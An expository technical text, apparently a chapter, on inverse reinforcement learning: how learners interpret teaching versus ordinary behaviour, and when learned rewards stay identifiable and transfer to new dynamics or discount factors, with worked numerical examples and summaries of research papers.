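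The first relation is noisy rationality, the second is Bayes' rule, and the third adds the reward now to the discounted reward later. They are circular because the value of an action depends on what the robot will believe afterwards, which depends on how likely the human was to take that action, which depends on its value. Fisac and colleagues solve them by working backwards from the last step of the task, finding values at each step that satisfy all three. The human gets no extra reward for teaching, so she teaches only when a better-informed robot will be more useful to her.

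Their test used a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toast and no spinach, while salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toast. The human and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast. In one scenario, the human wants soup and the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. A robot running ordinary IRL learns too little from this and fails to make the soup. The pragmatic robot infers that she would have used the turn to add spinach if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup. She acts the same way with both robots, so the outcomes differ only because the robots interpret her actions differently.

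With four possible recipes and a robot that had no initial favourite, the pragmatic pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time at $\beta = 5$, compared with 46% under ordinary IRL. When the human was much more erratic ($\beta = 1$), the figures were 29% and 24%. The humans were simulated, and the 97% result comes from one who behaved exactly as the robot assumed.

Even then, the person and the learner have to settle on the same solution. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human with a red and a blue button. The red button can mean the red object or the blue object, and either convention works as long as both sides adopt it.

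### The case for the literal reading

Milli and Dragan study what happens when the robot has the wrong model of the human. They prove that the four possible pairings of human and robot rank in the same order in any game where the two share a payoff, although adjacent pairings can tie.

| Shared payoff | Person | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | teaching | pragmatic |
| Second | teaching | literal |
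| Third | only doing the task | literal |
| Lowest | only doing the task | pragmatic |

The proof takes one line for each step down the table. The pragmatic learner is by definition the best partner for a teacher, so replacing it with a literal one cannot improve the result. A teacher adapts to the literal learner, so she does at least as well with it as someone who isn't teaching. The literal learner is by definition the best partner for someone who isn't teaching, so replacing it with a pragmatic one cannot improve the result either. Mistaking a non-teacher for a teacher therefore ranks last, below mistaking a teacher for a non-teacher.

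The ranking doesn't show how large the differences are, so it can't settle which learner to build. If nearly everyone teaches, the pragmatic learner's gain with people who teach could outweigh its loss with people who don't. That depends on how people actually behave, so Milli and Dragan ran both learners on the demonstrations from the grid experiment and counted how often each picked the right reward function out of eight. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal learner did with people who were. But the literal learner also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were teaching. That difference was not statistically significant, but the theory had predicted that the pragmatic learner would do better.

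One reason is that not everyone told to teach did so. The teacher model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teaching group, while the non-teacher model was the better fit for 89.7% of the non-teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture of teachers and non-teachers, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal learner's hardly changed. They point out that this can't be the whole explanation, since the pragmatic learner was still ahead in the simulation. Real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified, and those departures lowered the pragmatic learner's accuracy more than the literal learner's.

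Giving the pragmatic learner a better model of people did not fix this. A model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour predicted the teachers' moves far better, but the learner that used it was no more accurate. Milli and Dragan show with a small example how that can happen. Put in terms of trains, it has nine travellers. Three care about price, of whom two take train A and one takes train B. Six care about comfort, of whom two take B and four take C. The best predictor of who takes which train has exactly these proportions. A worse predictor has comfort-seekers taking B two thirds of the time. A learner that starts with even odds on the two preferences nevertheless infers better from the worse predictor, giving the nine true preferences a joint probability of 0.148 instead of 0.125. (The paper misprints an exponent here, but its definitions give 0.148.)

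The example works because the learner also makes a second mistake, which is to start with even odds that a person is a comfort-seeker. Comfort-seekers were more common, so they made up most of the people on train B, and the worse predictor's error happens to offset the mistaken odds. With the right starting odds, the accurate model would have done better. But a learner rarely has the right starting odds, so a good fit to behaviour is weak evidence that it has inferred the right preferences.

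This evidence comes from one set of grids. In the mushroom-guide study from the previous section, Sumers and colleagues also used real people's choices, but the pragmatic learners did better than the literal one. The results may differ because an instruction is obviously addressed to somebody, whereas a walk across a grid may not be.

### One block, two shapes

In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied to Milli and Dragan in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They argue that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control over the outcome, even if its model of her is inaccurate.

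In their example, a human and then a robot each add one block to a tower of two. The human wants one of two shapes. The wide one needs two blocks at the side, and the tall one needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose she wants the wide shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only $b = 0.2$. She places her block at the side.

A literal robot reasons that someone who wants the wide shape always goes to the side, while someone who wants the tall one can start with either block and so goes to the side half the time. Its new probability for the wide shape is

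$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b} = 0.33.$$

No assumption about how careful she is can raise this, since her move was a good one for both shapes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. Whenever $b$ is below a third, the ceiling is below a half, so the robot puts its own block on top and finishes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot still finishes the tall shape, so no move gets her what she wants.

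Their method, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, has the robot imagine a human who is planning for a slightly erratic literal robot. If that human wants the tall shape, she has a reason to place her block on top, because this shows the robot which shape she wants, whereas a block at the side might lead it to add a second one there. With each right block scored +1, each wrong one −1, and the imagined robot at $\beta = 1$, going on top is worth 1.76 to her and going to the side 1.32. If she wants the wide shape, the side is worth 0.68 and the top −0.24. Both moves are equally good for building the tall shape, but the top communicates it better, so the robot now takes a block at the side as evidence for the wide shape.

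The size of this effect depends on how careful the robot assumes she is. By the same formulas, the robot's probability for the wide shape rises from 0.2 to 0.31 if it assumes $\beta = 1$, to 0.71 at $\beta = 5$ and to 0.95 at $\beta = 10$, and it approaches 1 as $\beta$ increases further. At $\beta = 1$, the pragmatic robot still builds the wrong shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning is optimal in games where each aim has its own best signals, shared with no other aim, and signalling doesn't lower the score. In these games, the pair does as well as if the robot had known the aim all along. The block task meets both conditions, but the detour across the orange tile fails the second because it loses a point. The method takes little computation, with a running time proportional to the number of aims times the number of actions on each side. They tested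 it by calculation on the two-shape task, without participants.

Their own example also shows what worried Milli and Dragan. This table gives the share of people who get the shape they want, assuming that one in five wants the wide shape, the robot knows this, and nobody makes mistakes.

| | Person only building | Person teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

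The literal robot succeeds 80% of the time by building the tall shape for everybody. The pragmatic robot builds what every teacher wants, but it misreads half of the non-teachers who want the tall shape, because they start at the side. It succeeds more often than the literal robot if more than half of the people teach. If 70% teach, as in the grid experiment, it would succeed 88% of the time.

The reply seems right about control, because a person who learns how the pragmatic robot interprets her behaviour can always get what she wants from it, which isn't always possible with the literal robot. But the reply doesn't address the objection about people who never learn this.

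### What the teacher has to know about the learner

All these teachers know what the learner currently believes. Fisac and colleagues assume that the human can work it out from the robot's behaviour. In practice, the woman can't tell whether her assistant has already learned that she hates early flights, and she may spend her five minutes on that when it has learned nothing about her taste in hotels. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots might be better, partly because people would find them easier to teach. The learner could also report what it has learned.

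In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) had a robot arm ask questions that also showed the person what it had learned. In each question, the robot showed two ways of doing a task and asked which the person preferred. If a robot picks such questions only for the information it will gain, it may show one motion that carries plates low and stacks them, and another that carries them high and drops them in different places. The robot learns about height from the answer, but the person wrongly concludes that it doesn't know how to stack.

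Habibian and colleagues assumed that people expect a robot's questions to resemble what it has learned. If both options in a question stack the plates, the person infers that the robot probably knows about stacking, and if the options differ in height, that it is probably unsure about height. In their model, the person considers a question exponentially less likely the further the mean and spread of its options are from the mean and spread of what the robot would do if left alone. The robot chose questions by adding two scores, one for how much it would learn from the answer and one for how well the question would show the person what it had learned so far.

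In an online survey, 50 people watched questions chosen only to reveal the robot's state and correctly identified which preferences it was unsure about. Two in-person studies of ten people each compared the combined method with purely informative questions. In the first, people found the combined questions easier and more revealing, and rated the final behaviour about the same with both methods. Ten people are too few to show that the two methods learn equally well, although learning rates were also similar in simulations.

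The second study tested whether this was useful. In one task, the researchers secretly stopped the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve informative questions, people were unsure about everything, including what the robot had learned. After twelve combined questions, they correctly identified the choice of cup as what the robot hadn't learned. In the other task, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions. Nobody stopped before the limit of twelve when the robot asked informative questions, but people stopped after about six when it asked combined ones.

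A person's idea of what the learner knows can also go out of date. If the woman's husband teaches the assistant on Thursday, she may unknowingly repeat his lesson on Friday. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) studied this situation in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*. In their study, teachers build the comparisons themselves by showing the learner a better and a worse arrangement.

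They measure the effect in bits, where one bit halves the range of reward functions that the learner still considers possible. A learner that picks its own two-way question can expect at most one bit from it, because it doesn't know the answer in advance. A teacher who knows the answer can choose a pair of options that rules out three quarters of the possibilities, which is two bits. But if another teacher has already ruled out most of those, her pair gives the learner much less information than she expects.

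The learner's remedy is an understanding statement, a pair of arrangements that shows something it already believes. It can show its average belief, or it can estimate what the teacher thinks it knows and choose the true statement that most corrects her view. The paper calls the second kind a ToM-2 statement, for second-order theory of mind. In the paper's two-dimensional illustration, a teacher who has missed two bits of teaching recovers both bits from a ToM-2 statement, compared with 0.68 bits from a statement of the average belief.

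In simulations with four teachers taking turns, the number of rounds needed for good learning grew in proportion to the number of features. Learning took about 1.6 rounds per feature when the learner chose the questions, 1.1 when teachers heard no statements, 0.95 when they heard ToM-2 statements, and 0.8 when they knew exactly what the learner believed. With 20 or more features, average statements were no better than none.

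In the test with people, 101 participants taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each participant taught eight of the sixteen rounds, alternating with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. When statements were used, each of the participant's rounds opened with a statement, which they had to put into their own words before going on. The robot ended up closer to the true reward with ToM-2 statements than with no statements (by 0.30 standard deviations of the paired differences) or with average statements (by 0.24). Both differences are small but statistically significant. However, the final closeness also reflects the co-teacher's lessons. Counting only what the participants' own lessons added, ToM-2 statements beat no statements by 0.24, but their lead over average statements shrank to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

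The participants also went through two blocks in which the robot chose the questions, but the paper doesn't analyse those blocks. The finding that teachers need only half as many rounds therefore comes from simulation. The participants had a picture of the correct arrangement in front of them, whereas people have no such picture of their own preferences.

### Teachers who are still learning

The woman may be new to the booking site, or may never have taken a night train. Her behaviour will then change as she learns what works, even if her preferences stay the same. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated teachers who were still learning and found that they can be more informative than teachers whose behaviour has settled.

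Their simplest example has two buttons, which give an apple or a banana. Suppose the outcome is pure chance. An expert knows this and presses either button, so watching her reveals nothing about her tastes. A beginner who presses one and gets an apple becomes more likely to press it again if she likes apples, or to press the other one if she doesn't, so the change in her behaviour reveals her preference.

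This helps only if the learner correctly models the person as still learning. In a larger test on a five-by-five grid with 25 possible reward functions, Giles and Chan gave the learner 181 demonstrations from a beginner. When it modelled her as an expert with settled habits, the probability it assigned to the true reward function ended barely above the initial 4%. It did just as badly when it modelled a settled expert as a beginner. The earliest demonstrations misled the learner most, which supports the common practice of letting people try a task before recording them.

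In most cases the learner did much better when it assumed the person was learning in some reasonable way, even if it had the details wrong. But the simulated beginners came from three related algorithms, and real beginners will differ from all of them in ways this kind of test can't include.

### Learning the reading from examples

All these methods begin with a theory of how people turn preferences into behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model to infer the reward directly from behaviour, using data from tasks where the reward is already known. One part of the model condenses a few recordings of behaviour into a short code for the task. A second part uses that code to predict the reward in any situation. The model never has to predict what a person will do, so it avoids the problem in the train example, where the better predictor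 led to worse inferences.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data the method approaches the best possible inference from the behaviour. They also report that on simulated robot tasks it learned rewards as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, however poor they were. The behaviour can include gestures and other signals that wouldn't themselves help complete the task.

The guarantee holds only if people behave the same way later as they did in the training data. A model trained on people who knew they were teaching could misinterpret the same people's behaviour when they are just booking a train. Researchers also need to know the true rewards in the training data, so they usually give people goals instead of asking for their own.

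### Signs of a wrong reading

Some of these errors leave traces in the data, such as a run of inefficient detours. In the tile example, a person who isn't teaching takes the detour 27% of the time when orange is safe, so three in a row should happen about 2% of the time. A teacher would do it 88% of the time. A literal learner that sees three such detours should suspect that the person is trying to tell it something, or that she likes orange tiles for a reason its features don't capture.

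The opposite error shows up when the person later does something the learner had ruled out because she hadn't shown it. If the pragmatic learner has concluded from the direct route that orange is dangerous, and she then crosses an orange tile to save a step, she probably wasn't teaching the first time. The learner should then recheck everything else it inferred from her omissions.

If early demonstrations point to one reward function and later ones to another, the teacher may still have been learning the task, or her preferences may have changed. It may not be possible to tell which from the recordings alone. Lessons that give the learner almost no new information suggest that the teacher has lost track of what it knows, and an understanding statement is an easy way to check.

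A learner can also compare how well the two readings fit each person, as Milli and Dragan did, but their results show why it shouldn't simply adopt the better fit. A more direct test of the inference is to give the woman a goal, such as booking the cheapest trip to Lyon that arrives before noon, and see whether the learner recovers it from her bookings. But if she knows she is doing an exercise, she may demonstrate the goal more carefully than she normally would.

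## Checking whether the learned reward fits new tasks

A learner can interpret its teacher correctly and still end up with a reward function that fits the lesson but fails in the next task. In the mushroom example, green is worth +2 and spotted +1. Suppose the guide teaches in a part of the forest where every green mushroom is spotted and every spotted one is green. The learner already knows that red and solid are worth nothing. From how often the guide picks spotted green over solid red, it can eventually work out that green and spots are worth 3 points together, but not how to divide the points between them. Here are two possible divisions.

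| Weights | Spotted green | Solid green | Spotted red |
|---|---|---|---|
| green +2, spotted +1 (true) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| green 0, spotted +3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The difference matters when the learner reaches a patch with a solid green mushroom next to a spotted red one. The solid green scores one point higher under the true weights, but the spotted red scores three points higher under the false ones. A learner that splits the credit evenly, at 1.5 each, has to pick at random.

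A thousand more lessons in the same part of the forest wouldn't help the learner tell the true weights from the false ones, because both sets give the same probability to every choice the guide could make there. Even a single choice helps if the two sets give it different probabilities. For example, if the guide takes the solid green over the spotted red, the softmax at $\beta = 1$ gives that choice a probability of 0.73 under the true weights and 0.05 under the false ones. A learner that started with even odds then puts 94% probability on the true weights.

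This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the evidence, however much there is, could single out the true reward. For example, if every direct train to Lyon also left after nine, the woman's booking shows that she likes direct trains, departures after nine, or both. The assistant finds out which only when it has to choose between an early direct train and a late one with a change.

### Reward functions that behaviour cannot tell apart

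Tasks with several steps are ambiguous in another way, even when no two features always occur together. The learner sees which route a person takes, but not how much of the route's value she assigns to each step.

Potential shaping is a way of moving reward between steps without changing anyone's choices. Give each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

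$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose the woman can reach Lyon directly or through Dijon, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Give Dijon a potential of 5 and everywhere else zero. Arriving in Dijon now earns an extra 4.5 points, and leaving it costs 5. The cost comes one step later, so it counts as $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ and cancels the bonus exactly. The same cancellation happens along any route, which leaves only the potential of the starting point, and all her routes start in the same place. Her choices therefore stay the same, including how often she makes each mistake.

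A person's choice of a risky action depends on its average reward, so a learner can also raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another without changing the choice it predicts, as long as the average stays the same. Suppose the woman accepts a tight connection that travellers miss 10% of the time, although she could take a safe itinerary worth 0. The table gives three reward functions that explain her choice equally well. For each one, it shows the connection's average value at three rates of missing it.

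| Reward if she catches it | Reward if she misses it | 8% missed | 10% missed | 50% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −50 (true) | +5.2 | +4 | −20 |
| 0 | +40 | +3.2 | +4 | +20 |
| −100 | +940 | −16.8 | +4 | +420 |

In the lesson, all three rewards give the tight connection a value of 4. On a line where travellers miss half their connections, she would want the safe itinerary, but a learner with either of the other two rewards would book the tight one. The reward in the last row leads to the wrong choice even when the line becomes slightly more reliable.

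*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly which differences between reward functions a person's behaviour cannot reveal. If she chooses by a softmax over the long-run value of her actions, two reward functions produce the same behaviour only if they differ by potential shaping and by redistributing reward across an action's possible outcomes without changing its expected reward. If she always acts optimally, even more reward functions fit her behaviour. In the softmax case, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay as they were in the lesson, because every reward function that fits her behaviour ranks all possible plans in the same order.

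Ambiguity about the reward function stops being harmless when the dynamics change. Skalse and Abate extend a result from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* to prove that the usual models of behaviour can't guarantee that a learned reward function will transfer to different dynamics. Whatever the person did in the lesson, some reward functions that fit it equally well are as far apart under the new dynamics as a reward function and its opposite, the maximum on Skalse and Abate's distance measure. This is true even if the dynamics differ only slightly and in only one situation.

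Their example is a slippery grid. A step to the right lands on the square to the right, the one above that or the one below it, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 point for any move that ends further right, and another gives −1 for landing straight to the right but 2 for landing diagonally to the right. Under both functions, a step to the right earns 1 point on average. If both reverse the signs for moves to the left, they lead to identical behaviour on the slippery grid. On a dry grid, where every step goes straight, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

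The theorem holds under conditions that a designer may be able to avoid: all the teaching comes from one environment, the reward may depend on how an action turns out, and nothing limits how large or strange the reward function can be. The theorem also describes the worst case. The lesson doesn't rule out that the woman enjoys missing trains, but a learner won't necessarily conclude that she does. A sensible prior makes that conclusion unlikely, but then the learner is relying on the designer's assumptions instead of on anything she showed it.

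Potential shaping doesn't cause this result. Skalse and Abate show that on its own it is harmless under any dynamics, though it causes problems when the discount factor changes. They also find that the learner must know the dynamics of the lesson itself. If it believes that travellers miss 5% of connections when they miss 10%, it loses its guarantee even on the original line. A wrong $\beta$ does less damage with unlimited data, because it only scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor.

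### Teaching in two environments

One remedy is to watch the same person in different conditions. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study rewards that depend on the situation and the action, but not on the action's outcome. Such rewards cannot be directly redistributed across outcomes, but they can still be shaped using the average potential of the next situation. That average depends on the dynamics, so this shaping can do harm when the dynamics change.

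Cao and colleagues measure the ambiguity by counting. With $n$ situations and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to learn. The person's choice probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so they supply only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ numbers free. They prove that these free numbers are the long-run values of the situations. For any choice of these values, exactly one reward function is consistent with both the values and the observed behaviour.

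A second environment can remove the learner's freedom to add errors to the reward without changing the behaviour it implies. Suppose a woman is in either a city or a village, and each day she stays where she is or takes the bus to the other. During the first week of teaching, the bus always runs. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a learner could add certain errors to the true reward without changing her behaviour that week.

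| | Stay | Take the bus |
|---|---|---|
| City | +1 | +10 |
| Village | 0 | −9 |

The errors make being in the city worth 10 points more and leave the value of being in the village unchanged. In the city, staying gains 1 point now and $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ from being there tomorrow, while taking the bus gains 10 at once. In the village, staying gains nothing, and taking the bus loses 9 points now but gains $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ on arrival. Both options change by the same amount in each place, so the errors don't change her preference between staying and leaving.

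In the second week, drivers cancel half the buses, and she stays where she is when hers doesn't run. The errors remain hidden only if both options in the city again gain the same amount from them. Staying gains 10, as before, but taking the bus now gains 10 at once plus $0.9 \times 5$ from the even chance of still being in the city tomorrow, for a total of 14.5. If the errors were part of her real reward, she would be more willing to take the unreliable bus than she is. A learner that sees both weeks can therefore rule the errors out.

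The only possible errors left after both weeks are ones that add the same amount to every reward. These don't affect her choices as long as all the plans she compares have the same number of steps. Cao and colleagues prove in general that "sufficiently different" environments leave only this kind of error, and that two different discount factors can do the same.

To make "sufficiently different" easy to check, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. For every combination of situation and action, they write an equation stating that an error hidden in one environment is also hidden in the other. The unknowns are the changes in value for each situation in each environment, so there are $2n$ of them. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the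 rank of these equations, the number that are truly independent, is

$$2n - 1.$$

The city and village give four unknowns and a rank of 3, which is enough. If the buses had been equally reliable in both weeks, the rank would have been 2, and more weeks of the same kind would not have raised it.

Some preferences stay hidden no matter how many environments the learner observes a person in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for preferences about exogenous variables, which change in ways that depend only on their own past. If the woman can't influence the weather, her travel choices won't show how much she enjoys sunshine for its own sake. The assistant doesn't need to know this while it books trips to fixed places on fixed dates, but it does if she asks it to choose a holiday destination.

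They also show two ways to reduce what the learner has to infer. If the designer supplies a list of features, the learner needs only a few weights instead of a separate number for every situation and action, and a smaller list makes the reward easier to identify. If the learner will work in one particular new environment, it may not need the full reward. They give a condition under which any reward function that fits two environments also produces optimal behaviour in a given third one.

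A single environment can sometimes be enough if the reward is restricted. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that depend only on where the person is. They say that such a reward transfers to all dynamics if a table of her movements between situations, minus the identity matrix, has rank $n-1$, where $n$ is the number of situations, and that this nearly always holds when $n$ is large. The rank condition can't be enough by itself. If staying and taking the bus both took the woman to a random place, the condition would hold, but her choices would reveal nothing about which place she likes. The condition that Rolland and colleagues attribute to Cao and colleagues for this kind of reward is safer, because it requires that different actions lead to sufficiently different places.

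### Few demonstrations and similar environments

These results assume that the learner knows exactly how often the person takes each action. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) find that the rank condition can be misleading when the learner has only a limited number of demonstrations.

In the bus example, suppose the second week's bus runs 99% of the time instead of half the time. The rank is still 3, so the condition holds. But the errors now make the bus from the city look only 0.09 points better, down from 4.5. At $\beta = 1$, this shifts her choices by about two percentage points at most, so a learner would have to watch roughly two thousand choices to notice the shift.

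Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a more extreme case with one good place and one bad one. The person's actions make no difference in one environment and very little in the other. The rank condition holds, but the exact reverse of the true reward function fits the behaviour in both environments almost perfectly. A learner that adopts this reversed reward does badly in a new environment where actions do make a difference.

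Principal angles can replace the yes-or-no test of whether two environments together rule out every harmful error in the learned reward. The errors that data from one environment can't rule out form a flat space, like a plane through the origin, and the second environment has its own such space. Both spaces contain the constant errors, which do no harm. The angles measure how close the rest of the two spaces are to each other. If the smallest angle is close to zero, some harmful error is very hard to detect in both environments, so the learner needs far more precise data to rule it out.

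They use this measure to prove two guarantees that allow for imperfect data. If the learner infers a reward that explains demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments well enough, that reward transfers to any dynamics with a small loss. With demonstrations from only one environment, the reward still transfers to dynamics close to the original.

Skalse and Abate found no guarantee for small changes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour get one by restricting which reward functions the learner may consider. They don't let the reward depend on how an action turns out, and they limit its size. The reward function in the last row of the connection table, which gives 940 points for a missed train, breaks both rules. A designer can therefore get some transfer with these restrictions, but the woman's real reward must satisfy them too, and hers depends on whether she catches the train. The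 designer would have to treat a missed connection as a separate situation with its own reward.

### Letting the learner choose the conditions

If different conditions teach different things, the learner can ask for the ones it needs. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh distinguished ambiguity that new experiments can remove from harmless ambiguity, where two reward functions express the same preferences in different ways. They showed that a learner that can observe behaviour in any environment it chooses can identify a reward over $d$ situations to within an error of $\epsilon$, and that the number of environments it needs grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$. Doubling the number of situations therefore adds only a fixed number of environments.

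The following year, they extended the idea with Jiang in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Earlier methods were mostly designed to match a person's behaviour in the environments where it was observed, while this paper addresses new tasks. It covers a learner that chooses its own tasks and one that faces tasks somebody else has chosen to be as difficult as possible. For the second case, it gives an upper limit on the number of mistakes the learner can make.

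Real teachers can't demonstrate in every environment, and each demonstration takes time. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give the learner a fixed list of dynamics. In each round, the learner chooses one, and the expert demonstrates the same task under it. A robotics laboratory could do this by changing an object's weight or friction between demonstrations.

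The method starts with a warm-up phase, in which the learner goes through the list of dynamics in order because it has too little data to estimate which would be informative. In the active phase, it estimates for each set of dynamics how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to a change in each combination of weights, and compares this with what it has already learned about that combination. It then requests the dynamics with the largest information gain, defined here as new information relative to old.

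Suppose the learner has seen ten choices between spotted green and solid red mushrooms, and one between solid green and spotted red mushrooms. If every choice is equally informative, it has ten units of information about the sum of the two weights and one unit about their difference. Another choice of the first kind would increase its information about the sum by a tenth, while another of the second kind would double its information about the difference, so it should ask for the second kind.

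Villin and colleagues prove that after the warm-up, the learner's loss in the worst environment on the list shrinks roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rounds. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. Environments outside the list have a second source of loss, because some combinations of weights can't be learned from any of the listed dynamics. More demonstrations don't reduce this second loss.

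They tested the method on randomly generated tasks with 20 situations and 5 actions, using lists of ten dynamics. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new sets of dynamics after 100 demonstrations. In the evenly varied lists, all the dynamics differ from each other by about the same amount, while the unevenly varied lists mix similar and very different ones.

| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
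|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments on a list are evenly varied, taking each in turn does almost as well as choosing among them, so most of the improvement comes from variety. Choosing helps more when the list is uneven, because some of its environments give much the same information. Choosing had no advantage when all the dynamics on a list gave the same information.

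In the last two rows, the reward learned in one environment did worse than plain copying. Rewards transfer better than copied behaviour when the learner has seen varied conditions, but these figures suggest that they may not after a single lesson.

A second test used lists of 100 small mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals of different value. The active method without a warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in turn did after 100, hence the paper's figure of up to five times fewer demonstrations. The theorem covers the version with a warm-up but not this one. The warm-up version needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up, which Villin and colleagues take as a sign that the warm-up is longer than necessary. They couldn't calculate the right length, so they set it to a third of the demonstrations.

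Simulated experts made all the demonstrations, and the results depend on how those experts behave. The method assumes that the designer knows every relevant feature, that the reward is a weighted sum of them, and that the expert is noisily rational to a known degree. Villin and colleagues show that an expert's departure from this model adds a proportional loss. The learner also needs a good model of each set of dynamics, because it has to work out the best behaviour under each one.

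The learner's choice of mazes shows why a human teacher might be harder to learn from. It often asked for mazes with no way to reach any goal. A simulated expert wanders at random in such a maze, and the learner infers that all the ordinary squares are worth the same. A person would probably give up or complain. If a travel assistant asked the woman to book a trip on which every train was unacceptable, it would learn little from her clicks, and she might not agree to another teaching session.

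### Recombining parts of old lessons

A learner may also be able to handle a new task by combining parts of earlier lessons. *ConTraIRL* (2026) learns two abstract descriptions of each situation, one related to the dynamics and one to the goal. For each stage of a task, it averages the descriptions of the situations experts passed through, then rewards the learner for being in situations that resemble both averages at that stage.

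Suppose the woman has shown the assistant how she travels to client meetings by rail and how she goes on holiday by ferry. For a client meeting that requires a ferry, the method would combine the goal part from the rail lesson with the dynamics part from the holiday lesson. It needs earlier demonstrations of the new goal and of the new dynamics, but no single demonstration has to contain both. It also assumes that the two parts are separable. If she tolerates a slow ferry only because she is on holiday, combining them would give the wrong answer.

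### Which new tasks a lesson covers

Before an assistant uses a learned reward in a new task, its designer can go through these checks.

1. List the features that always occurred together in the lesson. If the new task has options that separate them, get one more choice from the person that separates them too.
2. Draw a range of reward functions from the posterior, plan the new task with each, and compare the plans. If they all lead to the same choices, the remaining ambiguity doesn't matter for this task. Use a broad prior, since a narrow one can produce agreement that the lesson doesn't support.
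3. Compare the dynamics with those of the lesson. If they are the same and the person showed her choices in the relevant situations, the lesson covers the task. If they differ slightly, it may still do so, provided the rewards have a limited size and don't depend on how an action turns out.
4. If the odds of a good or bad outcome have changed, find out what each outcome is worth to the person separately. One booking with a tight connection isn't enough to show how much she minds missing a train.
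5. If the dynamics are very different, look for lessons from at least two environments in which the person's actions had clearly different effects. Passing the rank condition is not enough when the environments are nearly alike.
6. Look for anything that the person couldn't influence in the lesson but the learner can influence now. An assistant that has only ever booked fixed dates has no evidence about which month she would choose.

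## Checking whether the learned reward fits longer horizons

A learned reward can also fail when the planning horizon changes but the dynamics stay the same. Suppose the woman has to choose one of two railcards and keep it. Card A is worth 1 point to her on every trip, starting with the first, and card B is worth nothing. She plans with a discount factor of 0.5, so card A is worth a total of $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$ points to her.

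Potential shaping, which moves reward between steps without changing anyone's choices, gives the learner another explanation. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a potential of −5 for holding card B, the reward for taking the card becomes $0.5 \times (-5) = -2.5$, and the reward on every later trip becomes $0.5 \times (-5) + 5 = 2.5$. Card B is then an investment, with one initial loss and a gain on each later trip. The discounted later gains are worth exactly 2.5, so the card's total value is 0, as it is under the true reward.

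The assistant then plans a year of travel and uses this learned reward with a larger discount factor.

| Discount factor | Card A | Card B, true reward | Card B, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

Above 0.7, the assistant buys the worthless card. Her choice in the lesson couldn't show whether card B had no value or she was too impatient to wait for its value.

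Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen with any model of behaviour that potential shaping leaves unchanged, which includes all the usual ones. In the worst case, even a tiny change in the discount factor does as much harm as a change in the dynamics. A more extreme false reward is enough to mislead a planner with a discount factor of 0.51. With a potential of −150, taking card B loses 75 points and holding it earns 75 a trip, so at 0.51 card B is worth 3.1, compared with 2.0 for card A. The theorem does not cover environments where actions have no effect on what comes next. The mushroom patches are one such environment, so a mushroom learner can change its discount factor safely.

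The learner also has to know the discount factor the woman used. If she plans at 0.90 and the learner assumes 0.89, then under the usual models the learned reward could have almost nothing in common with hers, whichever factor the learner plans with later. Skalse and Abate find this surprising because researchers tend to choose discount factors somewhat arbitrarily.

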